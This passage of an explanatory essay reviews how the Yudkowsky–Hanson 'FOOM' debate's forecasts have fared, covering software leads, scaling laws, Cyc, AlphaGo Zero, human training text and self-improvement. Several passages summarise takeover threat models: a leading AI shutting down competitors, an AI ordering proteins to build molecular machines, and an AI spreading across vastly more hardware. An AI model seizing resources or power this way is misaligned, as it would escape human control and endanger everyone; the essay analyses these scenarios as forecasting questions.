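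Faster growth is a stronger reason to think today's short leads could become important. In the 17-month example by Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than that of a rival following exactly the same path, either four months or seven days behind.

| Leader's improvement since the start | Four months ahead | Seven days ahead |
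|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.6 times | 1.03 times |
| 500-fold | 23 times | 1.4 times |
| Millionfold | 19,000 times | 28 times |

Yudkowsky described a seven-day lead that grows in this way until the leader can shut down its competitors. The bottom row is the least reliable because it is close to the point where the equation breaks down. If growth instead settles into a fast but steady exponential, as Ord finds plausible, the advantage stays at whatever level it has reached.

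The rival could also keep the gap from widening if copying sped up along with research. A rival that now needs four months to reproduce an improvement would have to do it in about two weeks once the leader was improving eight times as fast. Better AI could help with the copying, but only if the rival has access to AI nearly as good as the leader's and can find out what there is to copy.

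## How have the forecasts about computing power, data and design fared?

One project's chance of pulling far ahead also depends on what makes its AI better. One researcher may be able to remember a whole new design, but a company that needs more computing power has to buy it, usually from suppliers that also sell to its rivals. Yudkowsky expected better designs to matter most, while Hanson expected AIs' abilities to come mainly from computing power and content, meaning the knowledge and skills stored in a mind.

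### A mind on a 1996 desktop

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky suspected that Moravec had overestimated how much computing power a mind needs (page 257 of his ebook with Hanson). He thought a desktop from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human's. He didn't think evolution had designed the brain very cleverly, and he thought it must be inefficient because its neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. He called his guess about desktops a "very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it.

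Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. He expected superintelligent machines to exist someday, but thought new designs would contribute little to them compared with content and computing power.

The following year, a neural network called AlexNet greatly improved on earlier programs at recognizing objects in photographs. Neural networks were an old idea, but AlexNet's developers ran theirs on graphics processors, which let them train a much larger one in about a week. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the 2023 review of the two men's predictions, the computing power developers used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020, and nearly every advance depended on it. The reviewer concludes that Hanson was right about what may be the central trend in AI.

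For comparison, a desktop from 1996 might have had 32 megabytes of memory, enough for a network of 32 million parameters at one byte each. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about four times as many parameters.

In Yudkowsky's defense, his guess was about the best possible design, which nobody has found. He has since attributed AI's reliance on so much computing power to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to a basic fact about computer science. Some evidence also suggests that minds can run on less computing power. A commenter on the review pointed out that newer models with about 13 billion parameters were matching older ones ten times as large. At one byte per parameter, such a model needs 13 gigabytes of memory, only a few times what a good desktop had in 2008.

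But developers create these small models with far more computing power than a desktop can supply. A cheap computer may be able to run a capable mind that only an expensive one could have trained. So Yudkowsky's guess could still be true, but it was a poor guide to who would build capable AI and what they would need.

Better algorithms did matter a great deal. Ho and colleagues estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. If computing budgets grew 4.1-fold a year over the same eleven years, they rose about 5.5-million-fold. Because the two gains multiply, we can compare their logarithms. By that measure, computing power accounts for about 61 percent of the combined gain and algorithms for 39 percent. The two contributions can't be fully separated, however, because the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the amount of computing power, so much of what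 we count as algorithmic progress would have helped little on small computers.

### Scaling laws

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI measured how language models improve with more training. They found that the error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve, which they called a scaling law:

error = *a*·*C*^(−0.05)

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *a* is a constant. The law assumes that developers increase the size of the model and the amount of text in the right proportions. If the error starts at 100, it falls like this:

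| Computing power | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 89 |
| 100 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 71 |
| 1 million | 50 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about a tenth, so halving the error takes a million times as much computing power. Later versions of this scaling law also include a minimum error, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

This looks a lot like Yudkowsky's intelligence fizzle, in which each equal gain takes several times as much computing power as the last. In 2008 he wrote that with a stupid algorithm, a few orders of magnitude more computing power produces only a linear improvement. Language models use a stupid algorithm by that standard, but companies made them capable by paying for orders of magnitude more computing power.

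The scaling law doesn't prove that self-improvement would fizzle, partly because prediction error is not the same as ability. A small improvement in each step can make an AI much more likely to complete a long task. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, an AI that makes a mistake in 2 percent of steps succeeds 13 percent of the time. Halving the mistake rate raises its success rate to 37 percent, and halving it again raises it to 61 percent.

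The law also describes how error changes when developers add computing power but keep the same method. A better method can reach the same error with less computing power.

Most importantly, the returns on cognitive reinvestment depend on how much research the improved AI can do. By Epoch AI's figure, ability rises by 4.5 points with each doubling of training computation, which is another logarithmic curve. If each point makes research 9 percent more productive, each doubling makes it 47 percent more productive. If each point adds only 2 percent, each doubling adds 9 percent. We therefore can't tell from the scaling law alone whether progress would accelerate rapidly or fizzle.

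### Hanson's support for Cyc

At the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky argued that humans outcompete other animals because of the design of their brains, even though those animals have been doing things for millions of years longer. Hanson thought content would outweigh a better brain. If a group of people with improved brains were isolated in a forest, he expected ordinary people to outcompete them because of everything our society has accumulated.

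Cyc, Douglas Lenat's hand-entered collection of everyday knowledge, emphasized content more than any other AI project. Lenat believed that a program with enough knowledge could start learning by reading. In "I Heart Cyc", a December 2008 post, Hanson praised the "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" of Cyc's knowledge. He expected that if Lenat was anywhere near right, serious AI projects would import that knowledge, even if they used a different design.

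Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He suggested replacing all the English words in an AI with random symbols to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc might still count, but he thought it would have no knowledge of the real world, because its facts about Paris had meaning only for the people who read them. Hanson objected that replacing every word a person hears or speaks with a random symbol would also leave that person unable to hold a conversation.

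Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. According to the 2023 review, Cyc's database has grown to about 25 million statements, but leading AI systems don't use it. Hanson had acknowledged in 2011 that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format. The reviewer notes that Cyc still has customers, who can check how it reaches its conclusions, but thinks machine learning has surpassed it at nearly everything.

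Hanson's more general claim did better. Language models also receive words as arbitrary numbers and learn their meanings from how people use them. If someone consistently replaced every word in the training text with its own random symbol, a model could learn the same relationships between the symbols. Lenat was right that an AI could learn a lot from reading, but wrong that people first had to type in the knowledge it would need.

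### Three days of Go

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017, used almost no human content. DeepMind had trained earlier versions of AlphaGo on games between experts, using separate neural networks to choose moves and judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks, and DeepMind trained it by having it play against itself, starting with only the rules. It surpassed human players after three days.

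Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero favored his side, because the program had improved by discarding centuries of human knowledge. DeepMind also didn't need the market of companies selling specialized components that he thought Hanson's view implied. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without improving their own code.

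Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything by playing against itself. But he said Hanson could now keep believing in slow progress only by assuming that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast thinker can't learn quickly. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that programmers have long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He thought most work in the economy requires complicated combinations of these tools, and that finding one more could tell us little about whether a few would eventually be enough for that work. He said the best evidence would be how complex the strongest and broadest AI systems turned out to be.

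AlphaGo Zero's success is good evidence that people's knowledge of a subject can be less useful than they think. But Go is unusually easy to learn without help. Even two players who move at random will finish a game, and the rules determine who won, so the program gets useful feedback from the start. A program that writes random text gets almost none, because if it chooses from 50,000 words and word fragments, its chance of producing a particular answer ten pieces long is about one in 10^47.

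Later programs for more complicated games gave mixed results. DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II started by imitating human players. The 2023 review cites OpenAI's Dota 2 program as another example, but that program learned by playing against itself. People did design many of the rewards that guided it.

### Human text and checked answers

Language models start with human text, and the most capable ones have learned from a large share of everything people have written. According to the 2023 review, Google's report on its PaLM 2 model lists eighteen authors for the section on data, more than for the section on design. Developers decide partly by trial and error how much of the text should be computer code or languages other than English. This supports Hanson's view that content matters.

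Since 2024, AI companies have added training that works more like AlphaGo Zero's. A model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks the answers, for example by running the code the model wrote. The company then trains the model to make the successful attempts more likely. If the model solves a problem in 5 out of 100 attempts, training on those five can raise its success rate, and nobody has to write out a solution.

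DeepSeek tested this in January 2025 with a model called R1-Zero. Its score on a mathematics competition for American high school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during a stage of training that gave it no human solutions to imitate. But DeepSeek had first trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, much of it human writing. That earlier training made the model good enough to solve some problems by itself, and it needed those successes to learn from in the later stage.

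Training AI on tasks whose results a program can check reduces its need for human examples in subjects such as mathematics and programming, but training still starts with human text. The method also helps less where a program can't check the result quickly, as in managing a team or choosing a research problem.

Human content has been less of an obstacle to a single project than Hanson expected. In 2011 he wrote that Yudkowsky's AI would have to learn so well that it could go from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world within a few weeks, which he found very unlikely. In a training run of a few months, a language model now absorbs a large part of what people have written. Training takes an enormous number of computers, and other companies can use much of the same text. So content didn't keep individual AIs narrow, but it didn't give any one of them a large advantage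 either.

### How general a simple design proved to be

Yudkowsky and Hanson both underestimated how much a simple design could do. In a 2010 post in their ebook, Hanson called minds "vast complex structures" that, like cities, are best improved gradually. A transformer is mostly a stack of nearly identical layers, and GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 96. GPT-3 learned to translate, answer questions and write simple programs by learning to predict text, though nobody had built a separate part for each task. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay about AlphaGo Zero, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it could also apply to GPT-2 and GPT-3, since a standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialized programs.

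Yudkowsky later said that Hanson's view had left no room for something like GPT-3. He recalled arguing in the debate that people can design cars without having a special part of the brain for it. The 2023 review reports that a search of the ebook didn't find this argument. Yudkowsky did argue there that an AI able to do biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. But that prediction is about the breadth of an AI's abilities, and an AI with broad abilities could still have a complicated design.

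The result of the test Hanson proposed in 2017 depends on where we look for complexity. The code that defines a transformer can be short, but GPT-3 also has 175 billion parameters, whose values come from training. Hanson was wrong if he meant that people would have to build the complexity themselves, but right that a capable mind would contain a lot of it.

Hanson's best defense is that developers still do much more than choose a design. The reviewer cites an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 improved on its predecessor through hundreds of small changes. Altman's account fits Hanson's picture of innovation, though it leaves out the earlier switch to transformers.

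### Emulations and proteins

In 2008, Hanson thought brain emulations were slightly more likely to arrive before human-level AI than after it. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. In 2024, researchers completed a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a map is not yet a working emulation. The reviewer gives Yudkowsky only a little credit for this because both men were very uncertain about timing. Hanson's economic argument still holds, because a company can copy an AI worker as easily as an emulated one.

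In Yudkowsky's takeover scenario, an AI solves protein folding and builds molecular machines from proteins it orders by mail. Hanson doubted that "a few mail-order proteins" would be enough. Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, are already fairly general molecular factories. Hanson then pointed out how intelligent a week-old AI would have to be to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

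In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It had learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had already worked out, and it couldn't do other kinds of research. So a specialized program reached a milestone that, in Yudkowsky's story, a general mind reached after improving itself. This doesn't directly contradict him, because he had allowed for specialized programs like Deep Blue, and designing molecular machines is much harder than predicting a protein's shape. But AlphaFold 2 shows that solving one very difficult scientific problem isn't a reliable sign that an AI is close to foom.

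### Keeping score

The author of the 2023 review judged each prediction by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. This table summarizes the verdicts:

| Question | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI or emulations come first? | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Could AI projects easily share what their systems had learned? | Hanson |
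| Would improvements to one AI help others? | Hanson |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson |
| Would AI need human content? | Unclear |
| Would simple designs be very general? | Unclear |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, though someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight might call it a draw. The two questions about sharing are closely related, so counting them separately helps Hanson.

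A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* divided the credit differently. He thought Yudkowsky had been clearly better on how soon AI would arrive and how general its design would be, and Hanson better on the importance of computing power, heavy investment, and large projects that sell their products to the world. He also thought Hanson had been right about human content, and Yudkowsky right about sharing, since developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. But he considered it reasonable to wait before judging most of these questions.

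Another reader compared the debate to astrology, because people still disagree about what the predictions meant after seeing what happened. The complaint is reasonable for statements such as "architecture matters", but less so for Cyc or the 1996 desktop, where the two men expected noticeably different things.

Yudkowsky has given himself a better score. He wrote in 2017 that "reality held a more extreme position than I did" on the spectrum between him and Hanson, and said much the same after GPT-3. He admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against how quickly it improved. His claim has some merit on the generality of simple designs. But he also said he was surprised by how quickly these systems improved with more computing power, a result closer to Hanson's side. Placing the two on a single spectrum hides the fact that Yudkowsky was too cautious about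 the gains from computing power and Hanson about the generality of simple designs.

Hanson wrote in *Foom update* (2022) that little had changed. He acknowledged that simple designs trained on very large amounts of data had performed impressively on a wide range of tasks, and that design seemed to matter a lot. But he said these systems had done "basically zero" self-improvement, and the best were not much better than the second and third best. He considered this only weak evidence, since he thought human-level AI was still a long way off. His observation about self-improvement is now out of date, because AI companies use their own systems heavily in research, though people still direct the work.

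### Large gains before any recursion

In 2008, Yudkowsky thought an AI would probably need to improve itself to make very rapid gains. By 2021, he had accepted that developers might reach human-level ability, or somewhat beyond it, just by training larger systems. In that case, AI could advance quickly well before anything like foom began. He also found it more plausible that AI would stay near that level for a while before becoming superintelligent.

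This makes his forecast of powerful AI depend less on recursion, but it weakens his argument that recursion would take the world by surprise. Companies that train ever larger systems have to build data centers and find electricity for them, which takes time and is hard to hide. There may also be less unused hardware for a self-improving AI to take over. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI spreading to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, but an AI that already occupies one of the world's largest data centers couldn't do that.

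A model's owner could still use the computers used to train it to run a very large number of copies, since running a model takes much less computing power than training it. The sudden increase would then be in the number of minds, as in Hanson's model of emulations, and the copies might later find a better design.

In his 2008 post "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky considered an AI that gets better mostly because people keep improving it. He thought it possible but unlikely that such an AI would progress fairly smoothly up to average human ability, and said that this would count against him to some degree. Recent progress in language models looks a good deal like this scenario. He also described an outcome he thought should not happen, in which people push such an AI past the smartest humans and it keeps improving smoothly without understanding its own workings well enough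 to set off an intelligence explosion.
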